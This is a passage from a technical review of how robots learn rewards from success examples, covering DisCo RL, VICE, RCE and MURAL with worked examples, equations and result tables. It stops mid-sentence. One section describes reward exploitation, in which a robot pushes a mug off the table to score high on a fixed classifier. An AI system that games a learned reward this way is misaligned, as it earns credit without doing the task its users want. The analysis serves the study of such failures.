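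Separate clusters cause a different error. Suppose the mug may stand on either of two coasters 60 cm apart. A single Gaussian fitted to examples of both placements has its peak halfway between the coasters, on the bare table. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore also used a mixture of four Gaussians, which can have four separate peaks. The mixture worked in the task with four permitted locations, where the number of peaks matched the number of locations, but a user with a new task may not know how many peaks to allow.

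*TarGF* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does not choose the shape of the distribution in advance. It adds noise to the examples and trains a neural network to point from each noisy state back towards the original. The network learns which direction increases the density, and the reward is roughly the increase in log-density that a movement produces. In simulation, the method arranged 21 balls into a circle whose centre could be anywhere, a set of arrangements that no single Gaussian could describe. Methods that learn from a classifier, including recursive classification, failed at most of the ball tasks. But the extra flexibility requires data, and the furniture-tidying task used 756 example rooms. In that task, the learner also received object positions instead of images and moved the objects directly.

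### Images

Thirty images are far too few to fit a Gaussian over pixels. The images in Nasiriany and colleagues' experiment had 48 × 48 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 numbers, so the covariance matrix would have about 24 million separate entries. Thirty images can differ from their average in at most 29 independent directions. In every other direction the measured spread is zero, so the learner would treat any change as a violation.

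The researchers instead compressed each image to 64 numbers with a *variational autoencoder*, neural networks trained to encode images and reconstruct them. Pong trained the autoencoder on 5,120 random images from the simulator, so the 30 success examples were needed only to identify which of the 64 numbers mattered. DisCo RL fitted a diagonal Gaussian to the encoded examples, and the robot learned to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions.

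This works only if the compressed numbers represent relevant and irrelevant features separately, which the autoencoder's training does not guarantee. Suppose one number is the mug's offset plus the brightness of the room, and another is the offset minus the brightness. On a common scale, the offset has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the examples and the brightness has one of 10. Both numbers then have a standard deviation of about 10, so the diagonal Gaussian treats both as unimportant. The total penalty for an offset error of 5 is about 0.25, when it would have been 50 if the offset had a number to itself. Varying the light should have helped the learner ignore brightness, but it has also taught the learner to ignore the mug's offset. A full covariance matrix would capture the fact that the sum of the two numbers hardly varies, but estimating it would take many more examples.

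### Frequent states and successful states

Even a perfectly fitted distribution has a problem, which Eysenbach and colleagues point out. The density of the success examples shows how often a state appears among the user's successes, which differs from how likely that state is to be a success. Let e = 1 mean that the task is done, and let p_U(s) be how often the user visits state s. By Bayes' rule,

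$$p(s \mid e=1) = \frac{p(e=1 \mid s)\;p_U(s)}{p(e=1)}.$$

The robot's reward should depend on the factor p(e = 1 | s), but DisCo RL's reward also contains log p_U(s), a bonus for states that the user visits often.

Suppose the user puts the mug on a wobbly left-hand coaster 18 times and on a firm right-hand one twice. The mug stays put half the time on the left and every time on the right, so there are nine success examples on the left and two on the right. The density of examples is 4.5 times higher on the left, so the robot earns about 1.5 more reward per time step there, even though the right-hand coaster is twice as reliable.

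Eysenbach and colleagues say that this bias favours frequently visited states whether or not the user labelled them as successes. That overstates the bias for an exact density, since a state that never succeeds has a density of zero however often the user visits it. If success is all or nothing, the bias only makes the robot prefer the user's most common successes. This may be harmless unless those successes are hard for the robot to reach.

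The reward also gives the robot no reason to cover the other successes. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) subtracts the log-density of the robot's own states from its objective, so the reward for a state falls as the robot visits it more often. DisCo RL has no such term, so the robot does best by going to the densest state it can reach and staying there. Wu and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed the part of their method that suggests movements to the policy. The robot then usually arranged the objects in the same pattern.

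The objection also applies to using spread, since a small spread may reflect either a requirement or what the user happened to try. As with the cork coaster, telling which requires some record of states that did not succeed. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) uses such a record, rewarding a robot for visiting states that previously led to success and penalising it for visiting states that led to failure.

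## How does event-based inverse control turn examples into a reward?

Fu and colleagues' method, *variational inverse control with events* (VICE), trains a classifier to tell the user's success examples from states the robot has recently reached in its own practice, then computes a reward from the classifier's output. They derived the method by treating a reward as the logarithm of a probability, so that learning a reward from examples becomes fitting a probability model.

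### Rewards as probabilities

An *event* is a yes-or-no variable, e_t, which is 1 if the task is accomplished at time step t and 0 if it isn't. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the general approach, known as *control as inference*, which ties a variable of this kind to the reward:

$$p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{\,r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

Rewards have to be zero or negative because a probability can't exceed 1, but a designer can meet this requirement by subtracting a constant from any bounded reward.

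Choosing actions then becomes a problem of inference. Suppose that the event happened at every step. What did the robot probably do? If it would otherwise have acted at random, Bayes' rule gives each trajectory τ (a sequence of states and actions) the probability

$$p(\tau \mid e_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\; \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

When every action has a predictable result, adding one unit to a trajectory's total reward makes it about 2.7 times as probable. The resulting policy favours good actions but doesn't always take the best one. It maximises total reward plus its own *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are.

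Exact inference can overrate risky actions when results are unpredictable. Suppose the robot can slide the mug, which always leads to a future reward of −1, or toss it, which leads to 0 half the time and −10 the other half. The toss is worth −5 on average, but exact inference scores it at log(½e⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about −0.69, which beats sliding. This happens because exact inference assumes that the event happened, and therefore that the toss probably went well. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking behaviour. Fu and colleagues avoid it with *variational inference*, which here means looking for the best approximation in which only the policy may change and the world behaves as it really does, so the toss scores −5.

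### Three ways to ask for success

With inference, the designer can also choose what to assume about when the event happens. Fu and colleagues call each choice a *query*. With ALL, the event happens at every step, which suits a task such as keeping a tray level. With AT, it happens at one specified step, such as the end of the trial. With ANY, it happens at least once, at an unspecified step.

Let Q(s_t, a_t) be the log-probability that the event will happen as the query requires from step t onwards, given the current state and action. Let V(s_t) = log ∫ exp Q(s_t, a) da, which behaves like a softened maximum of Q over the available actions. For ALL, the robot must succeed now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

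$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right].$$

For ANY, the robot either succeeds now, or fails now and succeeds later:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\left[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\right]\Big).$$

AT uses the ALL equation but counts the event's log-probability only at the chosen step. These equations are for exact inference. The variational versions have the same structure but score whole trajectories and average over the outcomes that actually occur.

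The ALL and ANY queries can rank the same two plans in opposite orders. Suppose a trial has three steps. The first plan keeps the mug near the coaster, with a 0.3 probability of success at each step. The second spends two steps lining up the mug, with a 0.01 probability of success at each, and then places it with a 0.9 probability of success. Under ALL, the first plan scores 0.027 and the second 0.00009, so the first scores 300 times higher. Under ANY, the first scores 0.66 and the second 0.90.

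Fu and colleagues looked for this difference in two simulated tasks, using hand-written event probabilities that fell with distance from a target. In Lobber, an arm threw a block at the target. Over five runs, the block's closest approach averaged 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL, while its average distance was nearly the same (0.61 and 0.59). The block was expected to get closer under ANY, but the spread between runs was about 0.2, so this is weak evidence. In HalfCheetah, a running robot had to reach a position. Its average distance was 1.35 under ANY and 1.33 under ALL, and its closest approach was 0.97 and 2.01. The 2.01 looks like an error, since the closest approach can't be larger than the average distance in the same runs.

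The ANY query can overestimate success when the event probability reflects a classifier's uncertainty. Suppose the mug rests on the coaster's rim and the classifier gives it a 30% chance of being a success. If the robot leaves it there for ten steps, the ANY formula counts each step as an independent chance and gives 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, even though the mug hasn't moved and is no more likely to be properly on the coaster. Under ALL, the same ten steps score 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million, so the robot has a strong incentive to push the mug further in.

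### Why photographs of success can be enough

The query also determines what kind of examples the learner should receive. For ALL, the model assumes that the examples are drawn evenly from all the steps of performances in which the event happened at every step. These performances are full demonstrations, and Fu and colleagues point out that ALL corresponds to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Even a hand reaching for the mug would have to count as the event, so "event" would mean something like "acting as the expert acts".

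AT needs only states from the specified time, and ANY needs only those from the first moment of success. A photograph of a mug on a coaster fits both far better, because neither query assumes anything about what happened earlier. The fit is still imperfect, because the robot's arm is probably touching the mug at the first moment of success, whereas the user may have photographed the mug with no robot in view. The original algorithm also requires an action with each example, which a photograph doesn't contain. Singh and colleagues later filled in the missing actions from the robot's current policy.

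### Learning the event probability

*Control as inference* starts from a known reward and finds actions. VICE also has to infer the reward from examples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these two problems as two queries in one probability model.

Let p_θ(s, a) be the event probability that a neural network with weights θ assigns to a state and action. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the user's examples as probable as possible among all successes. The log-likelihood rises fastest in the direction

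$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

The first term raises the network's output on the user's examples. The second lowers it on outcomes the model currently rates as likely successes. If the model wrongly gives a high score to mugs standing beside the coaster, the second term lowers that score, and no examples raise it again. Training stops when the two terms cancel.

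To compute the second term, the learner needs samples of states that are successful according to the model and that the robot could physically reach. The robot can produce these itself by learning a policy that seeks out high values of p_θ, because the states it visits serve as approximate samples from the model. These states become the negatives, which the usual classifier method leaves unspecified.

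Fu and colleagues combine the two parts with a *discriminator*, a classifier that the algorithm retrains throughout learning to separate the success examples from the robot's recent states. They took its form from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method for full demonstrations:

$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

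The algorithm already knows π(a | s), the probability with which the current policy takes the action, so training adjusts only p_θ. If p_θ is 0.4 and π is 0.1, the discriminator's output is 0.8. The reward is the discriminator's log-odds, in which the denominators cancel:

$$\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta) = \log p_\theta(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The first part of the reward is the learned log-probability of the event. The second, averaged over the policy's actions, is the entropy term already present in control as inference. With the ALL query, maximizing this reward is the same as solving the original control problem with a learned event probability. With the ANY query, the event probability goes through the ANY recursion instead of a plain sum.

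In each round of training, the robot runs its current policy and records what happens, the discriminator trains with the user's examples as positives and those records as negatives, and the policy trains on the new reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. The discriminator formula leaves out how often the policy visits each state, so the negatives are a biased sample of what the theory requires.

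### Which features the discriminator uses

A discriminator that could learn any function would settle on a simple ratio. If p_ex is the density of a state and action among the examples and p_rob their density in the robot's recent practice, the best possible output is p_ex / (p_ex + p_rob), and the log-odds reward is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ex}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{rob}}(s,a)}.$$

If the features of the scene vary independently, this logarithm is a sum with one term for each feature. Suppose the robot has just begun to put the mug on the coaster, and always leaves the handle pointing right because of how it grips the mug.

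| Feature of the state | Share of examples | Share of robot's recent states | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 100% | 2% | +3.9 |
| Coaster is cork | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Lamp is on | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Handle points right | 25% | 100% | −1.4 |

In VICE, a feature affects the reward if its distribution in the examples differs from its distribution in the robot's practice, whether or not it varies among the examples. Cork is equally common in both, so it has no effect, as with the success classifier described earlier. Valiant's deletion procedure and a fitted Gaussian would both have kept it as a requirement. The lamp has no effect either, but only because the robot practised under the same mix of lighting as in the user's photographs.

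The robot loses reward for always leaving the handle on the right, even though the handle pointed in all four directions equally often in the examples, which should mean its direction doesn't matter. This is because exact matching requires the robot to reproduce the variation in the examples, which isn't the same as being indifferent to handle direction. The loss is small compared with the loss for missing the coaster, which no example does, and a discriminator with limited capacity may never detect the mismatch in handle directions.

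Matching also changes how the robot responds to the user's habits. In the earlier example with nine successes on a wobbly left-hand coaster and two on a firm right-hand one, DisCo RL's reward was always higher on the left. The VICE reward falls wherever the robot goes too often, which pushes the robot towards a nine-to-two split between the coasters. It would use both, but still favour the less reliable one because the user did.

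As the robot improves, the reward for the mug's position shrinks. When half of the robot's states show the mug on the coaster, that term falls to 0.7, and when all of them do, it is zero. At a perfect match, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine note that an ordinary discriminator is then useless as a reward for further training. Their special form still provides a usable reward, log p_θ, which ranks the actions because an output of ½ means that p_θ(s, a) equals π(a | s).

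### Why fixed negatives invite exploitation

One alternative is to train a success classifier once, using states from a randomly moving robot as the negatives, but this can lead to classifier exploitation, where the robot earns a high reward without completing the task. A randomly moving arm rarely shifts the mug far, so nearly all the negatives show it close to where it started. "The mug is somewhere else" then separates successes from negatives almost as well as "the mug is on the coaster". A robot that learns from this classifier may push the mug off the table and collect a high reward. Since the classifier never changes, nothing corrects the mistake, and more practice makes it worse.

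VICE adds the state with the mug on the floor to the next round of negatives. No success example resembles that state, so its score drops and the policy has to change to earn a high score. The policy can exploit an error like this only until the discriminator has trained on enough of the robot's visits to that state.

But a closed loophole can reopen. Once the robot stops pushing mugs off the table, those states disappear from its recent practice, and the discriminator may stop giving them low scores. Fu, Luo and Levine reduced this problem by mixing in negative examples from the previous 20 rounds.

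The robot's successes also enter the negatives, where they are in effect mislabelled. This does limited harm if the discriminator can't tell them from the user's examples. When half of the robot's states are successes, the output for "mug on coaster" is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and it falls to its minimum of 0.5 when all of them are. But with too few examples, a neural network can memorise the user's pictures and reject every new success. Singh and colleagues say that VICE can need several thousand examples to prevent this overfitting. With 80 photographs, their version of it failed all ten trials of the real mug task until they let the robot ask for labels.

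Exploitation remains a problem for newer learned rewards. *CriticHack* (2026) reports drawer experiments in which a real robot practised with a learned visual reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8% of 120 trials before practice to 24% afterwards. Success rose only from 11% to 18%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Maze, Ant and Pusher

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier in three simulated tasks. In Maze, the learner had to move a point to a goal using 64-by-64-pixel overhead images, and it received 1,000 success states. In Ant, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, with 500 success states that listed its joint angles and position. In Pusher, an arm had to push a cylinder to a goal using camera images and its own joint readings, with 10,000 success states. The fixed classifier's negative examples came from a random policy. A third learner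 received the true binary reward, 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. Results are final distances from the goal, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
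| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The Pusher result is the clearest, because the runs differed by only about 0.01 for both VICE and the fixed classifier. In Maze, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the spread between runs. In Ant, the fixed classifier with the ANY query left the robot 3.93 metres from the goal on average, farther than it started, as one would expect if it was exploiting the classifier.

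The choice of query hardly affected VICE, which is odd because the ALL query is supposed to need demonstrations and here it received only success states. A likely explanation is that the summed log-probabilities reward the robot for reaching the goal soon and staying there, which is also good behaviour for these tasks.

VICE beat the true binary reward in Ant and Pusher, even though the binary reward contains no mistakes. This was probably because the discriminator's output rose as the robot approached the goal region. In Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances from arm to block and from block to goal, which the robot couldn't have calculated from images alone.

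This helpful slope isn't guaranteed. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier trained to convergence can put a sharp boundary anywhere between the examples and the robot's states, leaving everything on the robot's side with almost no reward. In one of the paper's mazes, VICE rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, and the robot got stuck behind a wall. MURAL trains the classifier once with a state labeled as a success and once with it labeled as a failure, then compares how confidently each version fits its label. In the simplest case, where the classifier learns about every state separately, a state outside the examples that the robot has visited N times gets a reward of 1/(N + 2), so unfamiliar states remain worth exploring. MURAL learned faster than VICE in the paper's maze and robot tasks.

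The experiments by Fu and colleagues are a weak test of learning which features matter, because the examples came from the same simulated scenes in which the robot acted. Light and background were the same in positives and negatives, so their terms in the ratio cancelled. The experiments therefore don't show how the discriminator would treat them in a real kitchen. Fu and colleagues didn't test a robot in a scene that looked different from its examples. They also didn't vary the number or diversity of examples within a task, so we can't tell whether Pusher needed the 10,000 states they used.

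### Newer rewards that use the same ratio

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* uses the same log-odds reward as VICE, with the robot's own successful attempts as positives and its failed ones as negatives. The set of positives grows as the robot improves, and successes are no longer mislabelled, but a person or a program has to judge every attempt, which VICE doesn't require. The learner clips the log-odds and adds them to the ordinary reward for success. When actions have predictable results, any policy that maximises this sum also maximises success.

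On four simulated tasks, this reward let a pretrained robot model reach 90% success in about half as many steps as the success reward alone. A version whose positives stayed fixed, as they do in VICE, did worse on a larger set of simulated tasks. When the robot began untrained, with 200 demonstrations, growing and fixed positives worked equally well, probably because the early attempts nearly all failed and the negatives were much the same. The robot learned more slowly as the researchers mixed more successes into the negatives.

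*PDM* (2026) applies the ratio to legged robots without a fixed set of examples. It trains two policies at the same time, along with a discriminator that tells their states apart. The discriminator's log-odds are the reward for one policy, and the same log-odds with the sign reversed are the reward for the other, so each policy is rewarded for reaching states that resemble the other's.

Designers can also choose in advance which features can affect the reward by restricting the discriminator's inputs. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the discriminator separates human-written answers from a language model's answers using eight numbers, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics and the length. Other differences, such as punctuation, can affect the reward only if they change one of those numbers. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026)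 does something similar for generative models. It gives the discriminator only the features that a pretrained network extracts, which also reduces the number of dimensions it has to learn from limited data.

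## How can a robot learn from examples without a separate reward function?

Methods such as VICE work in two stages. A classifier produces a reward, and then a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions lead to later reward, usually by training a *value function* that predicts the future reward after each action. Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), skips the first stage. It trains a function very similar to a value function directly on the success examples and the records of the robot's practice.

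### The probability of future success

RCE maximises the probability that the task is done at a randomly chosen future moment. That moment is Δ steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ, so near moments are more likely than distant ones. If e_{t+} is the event at that moment, the objective is

$$p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[p(e_{t+\Delta}=1\mid s_{t+\Delta})\big].$$

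With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the moment is 99 steps ahead on average. The robot scores well if it finishes the task soon and leaves it finished. RCE's objective avoids the ANY query's problem with a mug on the coaster's rim, where a 30% chance of success grew to 97% over ten steps. The objective averages over moments, so a mug that stays on the rim scores 30% however long it stays there.

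To estimate this probability, RCE trains a classifier C(s, a) of *future* success. Its positives are the states and actions that later led to success, with a total weight of p(e_{t+} = 1). Its negatives are all the states and actions from practice, including the successful ones, with a total weight of 1. An action that leads to success with probability p then counts p times as a positive for each time it counts as a negative. The best output is p / (1 + p), which means that

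$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a).$$

Even an action that is certain to succeed should get an output of only 0.5, because it has equal weight in both groups.

### Three steps to a usable loss

The difficulty is that nobody has labelled the positives. The user's photographs show finished tasks, and the robot's records show what it did but not whether it worked. If the labels existed, training would mean maximising

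$$p(e_{t+}=1)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{positives}}[\log C] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}[\log(1-C)].$$

Eysenbach and colleagues turn this into something the robot can compute. They first replace the average over positives with an average over all practice, in which each state and action counts in proportion to its probability of future success:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}\big[p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s,a)\log C + \log(1-C)\big].$$

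Next, they split that probability into success now and success later:

$$p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{\pi}(e_{t+}=1\mid s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Finally, they replace both parts with quantities that the robot has. The user's success examples stand in for success now. For success later, the algorithm uses the classifier's own estimate one step ahead, w, which is the average of C / (1 − C) over the policy's next action. The result, which the algorithm maximises, is

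$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log C] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{practice}}\big[\gamma w\log C + \log(1-C)\big].$$

The first term raises the classifier's output on the success examples. The last term lowers the output on every recorded step, and the middle term raises it again on steps that lead to a high output at the next step. Eysenbach calls the method "recursive" because it infers each label from the prediction at the next time step. The policy learns to choose actions with a high output. The photographs don't include actions, so the algorithm fills them in from the current policy, as Singh and colleagues did for VICE.

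The full derivation also multiplies the first term by the overall share of the user's states that were successes, but the published loss omits this factor. Omitting it scales every estimate by the same constant, so the best action doesn't change, but the estimates are no longer true probabilities. If 1% of the user's states were successes, the estimates would be 100 times too high. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated. They compare this to a known problem with value functions, though the missing factor could explain some of it.

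### A chain of three states

Substituting the classifier's ratio into the equation for success now and later gives

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right].$$

This has the form of a *Bellman equation*, the standard rule that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The term (1 − γ)p(e_t = 1 | s_t) takes the place of the reward. The robot never computes this term, because the success examples supply its effect during training.

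Suppose a robot lifts a mug from the table to a point above a coaster, then puts it on the coaster, where it stays. Only the last state is a success, and γ is 0.9. For the mug on the coaster, the ratio x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. One step earlier the ratio is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and two steps earlier it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. From the first state to the last, the classifier's outputs are about 0.45, 0.47 and 0.5.

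The estimates reach those values gradually. If they all start at zero and the algorithm applies the equation to every state at once in each round, they change as follows.

| Rounds | Mug on the table | Mug above the coaster | Mug on the coaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

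The user never supplied a picture of a mug in the air, so that state gets its value from the recorded step that leads from it to the coaster. Values move back only one step per round, which is slow when an attempt lasts 150 steps. To speed this up, the researchers averaged two labels, one based on the classifier's prediction one step ahead and the other on its prediction ten steps ahead. This substantially improved the results on two of the three tasks where they tested it, pushing a puck and opening a drawer.

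Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the estimates converge when the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. They also proved that choosing the action with the highest value never makes the policy worse. These proofs don't cover neural networks, which the robot would need to generalise to new mugs and kitchens.

### How often did the user try?

Rearranging the formula that showed the bias in DisCo RL gives the probability that a state is a success as

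$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1),$$

where p_U(s) is again how often the user visited the state. The success examples show only the numerator of the fraction. In the earlier example with two coasters, the user got nine successes from 18 tries on the left and two from two tries on the right. Nine tries on the left and 20 on the right could have produced the same examples, with success rates of 100% and 10%, so no method can recover the success rates from the examples without a further assumption.

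RCE usually assumes that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's records. This assumption lets the success examples replace the unknown probability in the derivation. The implied reward is then proportional to a state's frequency among the examples divided by its frequency in the records. VICE uses the logarithm of the same kind of ratio, so RCE, like VICE, ignores features that are equally common in the examples and the records, such as the cork coaster.

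The assumption often fails, because people and robots move differently. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly reaches the shelf near the floor. The high shelf is common in the examples and rare in the robot's records, so the robot learns to prefer it, even though it may be much harder to reach. The researchers say that earlier methods relied on this assumption implicitly, and that RCE worked in experiments that violated it.

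### Should the robot cover all the successes?

The alternative is to assume nothing about the user's habits and prepare for the worst. In this version, which the researchers call *robust example-based control*, the policy maximises its success rate under whichever p_U makes that rate lowest:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p_U}\;\int p^{\pi}(s)\,\frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\,ds.$$

Here p^π(s) is the share of time the robot spends in state s, discounted as before, and the formula leaves out a constant. Write p_ex(s) for the density of the examples, p_U(s | e = 1). The worst p_U is proportional to √(p^π(s) p_ex(s)), which makes success least likely in the states that the robot visits most relative to the examples. Putting this back into the formula gives a score of

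$$\left(\int\sqrt{p^{\pi}(s)\,p_{\text{ex}}(s)}\,ds\right)^{2} = \left(1-\tfrac12 H^2\right)^{2},\qquad H^2=\int\left(\sqrt{p^{\pi}(s)}-\sqrt{p_{\text{ex}}(s)}\right)^2 ds.$$

H² is the *squared Hellinger distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and 2 when they don't overlap. The policy that does best in the worst case is therefore the one whose distribution of states is closest to that of the examples.

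The two objectives treat variation differently. Suppose the user's photographs show the mug's handle pointing in four directions equally often, and all four count fully as success. One robot always leaves the handle pointing right, and another uses all four directions equally. We ignore the time they take to get the mug onto the coaster. Under the first objective, with the true success probabilities, both robots score 1, so a robot can choose whichever direction is easiest. Under the worst-case objective, the first robot scores (√0.25)² = 0.25 and the second scores 1. This objective therefore requires the robot to reproduce the variation in the examples, as exact matching in VICE does.

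Covering the successes is useful if some examples are wrong. If the user later realises that a handle pointing right is in the way, the second robot still succeeds three times in four, while the first always fails. But covering the successes is a poor rule for features the user doesn't care about, because a robot that could succeed every time with the handle to the right would have to practise three other grips.

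In practice, RCE falls between the two. Eysenbach and colleagues ran it on a simple navigation task with two clusters of success states. When the records were fixed and covered the space evenly, the robot went straight to the nearer cluster. When the algorithm kept adding new records from the current policy, the robot learned to visit both, because each visit to a success state made that state more common in the records and so lowered the estimate for it. The researchers used this second procedure in their main experiments. They call their theoretical explanation of it "quite weak", since it assumes that the robot can spend every time step in a success state.

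In *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied robots that learn only from existing records. They showed that a policy can raise a lower bound on RCE's objective by matching the distribution of the success examples, as if it were imitating an expert who could teleport straight to the finished task. Unlike the original objective, this bound penalises the robot that always points the handle right, a drawback they don't discuss. In their tests, a version of RCE adapted to fixed records solved three of four tasks, though its performance fluctuated during training. Their own method solved all four, including a simulated kitchen task with a microwave.

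### What the experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. A robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift it, put a lid on a box and move an object between bins. A robot hand had to open a door and hammer a nail into a board. The robot received object positions and its own joint or gripper readings, not images.

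The experiments compared RCE with VICE and several other methods that learn a reward first, and with SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else. Like RCE, SQIL has no reward network. RCE did best on every task, and it was the only method to make any progress on bin picking and hammering. SQIL was the next best, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

Ablett and colleagues later found the opposite: SQIL beat RCE in almost all cases. They traced the disagreement to the earlier implementation of SQIL, which used a different loss from the original and lacked RCE's ten-step predictions. When they reran the comparison with the published RCE code and gave SQIL those predictions, the two performed almost identically. SQIL with its original squared-error loss did even better. RCE's earlier lead was therefore probably due to looking further ahead, not to its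 loss. The comparison doesn't settle whether robots learn better without a separate reward network, since SQIL doesn't have one either.

Three further tasks used camera images. In the first, the robot had to reach a puck whose starting position varied within a square 4 cm across, which is a mild test of generalisation. In the second, described earlier, the object's radius varied between 5 and 10 cm. An exact calculation of the ratio would give no reward for a size that wasn't among the examples, so the robot's success depended on how the neural network generalised. The other methods also learned to reach to some extent, but more slowly. Only RCE made progress on the third task, clearing an object off the table.

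The first part of the image network, the *encoder*, had random weights that the algorithm never trained. In preliminary experiments, this worked at least as well as training the encoder and was much faster. Any learned invariance to the object's size must therefore have come from the layers after the encoder. The random encoder's performance also suggests that the scenes were visually simple. Random weights wouldn't be expected to filter out shadows or a patterned tablecloth, and these experiments varied neither.

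Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that RCE failed on image versions of the seven manipulation tasks because its recursive labels require training a network on its own predictions, which is hard when the inputs are images.

The robot performed about as well with 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening a drawer as it did with 200. A robot can't learn which features to ignore from one example, but one was enough for the drawer task because the robot could reproduce it almost exactly, with the drawer open and its gripper on the handle.

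### What the example sets could teach

The researchers generated most of their examples with short programs, so we can see exactly what varied.

| Task | What varied | What stayed the same | Needed for success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | How far the drawer was open | Gripper touching the handle | No |
| Push a puck | Puck's place in a 10 cm square | Gripper touching the puck | No |
| Lift a puck | Height, from 8 to 12 cm | Puck inside the gripper | Yes |
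| Move an object to a bin | Object's place in a 12 cm square | Object inside the gripper | No |
| Clear the table | Gripper's position | No object in the scene | Yes |

The robot can learn from the drawer examples that the exact opening doesn't matter within the range shown, but not that it may let go of the handle. Contact with the handle occurs in every example but only some of the time in practice, so the ratio makes contact count as part of success, unlike the cork coaster, which was also there in practice. A robot trained on similar examples of the mug task, with the gripper always around the mug, would have no reason to release it.

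Contact is needed when the robot lifts a puck, because the puck would otherwise fall. The examples don't distinguish this case from the bin task, where the robot could put the object down and move away. The evaluation wouldn't have revealed the difference either, because it measured how far the drawer or object had moved, not what the gripper did afterwards. The constant contact may have helped the robot learn, if the network gave some credit for touching the handle before the drawer moved.

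For the table-clearing task, the program made examples of success by deleting the object and putting the gripper at a random point in a 40 cm by 40 cm region. These examples can teach the robot that the gripper's position is irrelevant, but not where the object should go, because the object isn't in any of them. Pushing the object over the edge clears the table, and the robot got full marks in the evaluation once the object was far enough away in either direction. Someone who wanted their mugs cleared from the table would need to show where the mugs belong.

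### Learning from recorded attempts

RCE still trains its classifier on the success examples, which can be a problem when there are few of them. In *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) keep the examples out of most of the training. Their robot learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, with no further practice. Like RCE, the method assumes that a state's reward is proportional to its frequency among the examples divided by its frequency in the recorded attempts, so including a photograph twice doubles its influence.

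The method first trains a network f(s, a, s_f) to distinguish states that really did follow an action from states picked at random from the records. Its best output is

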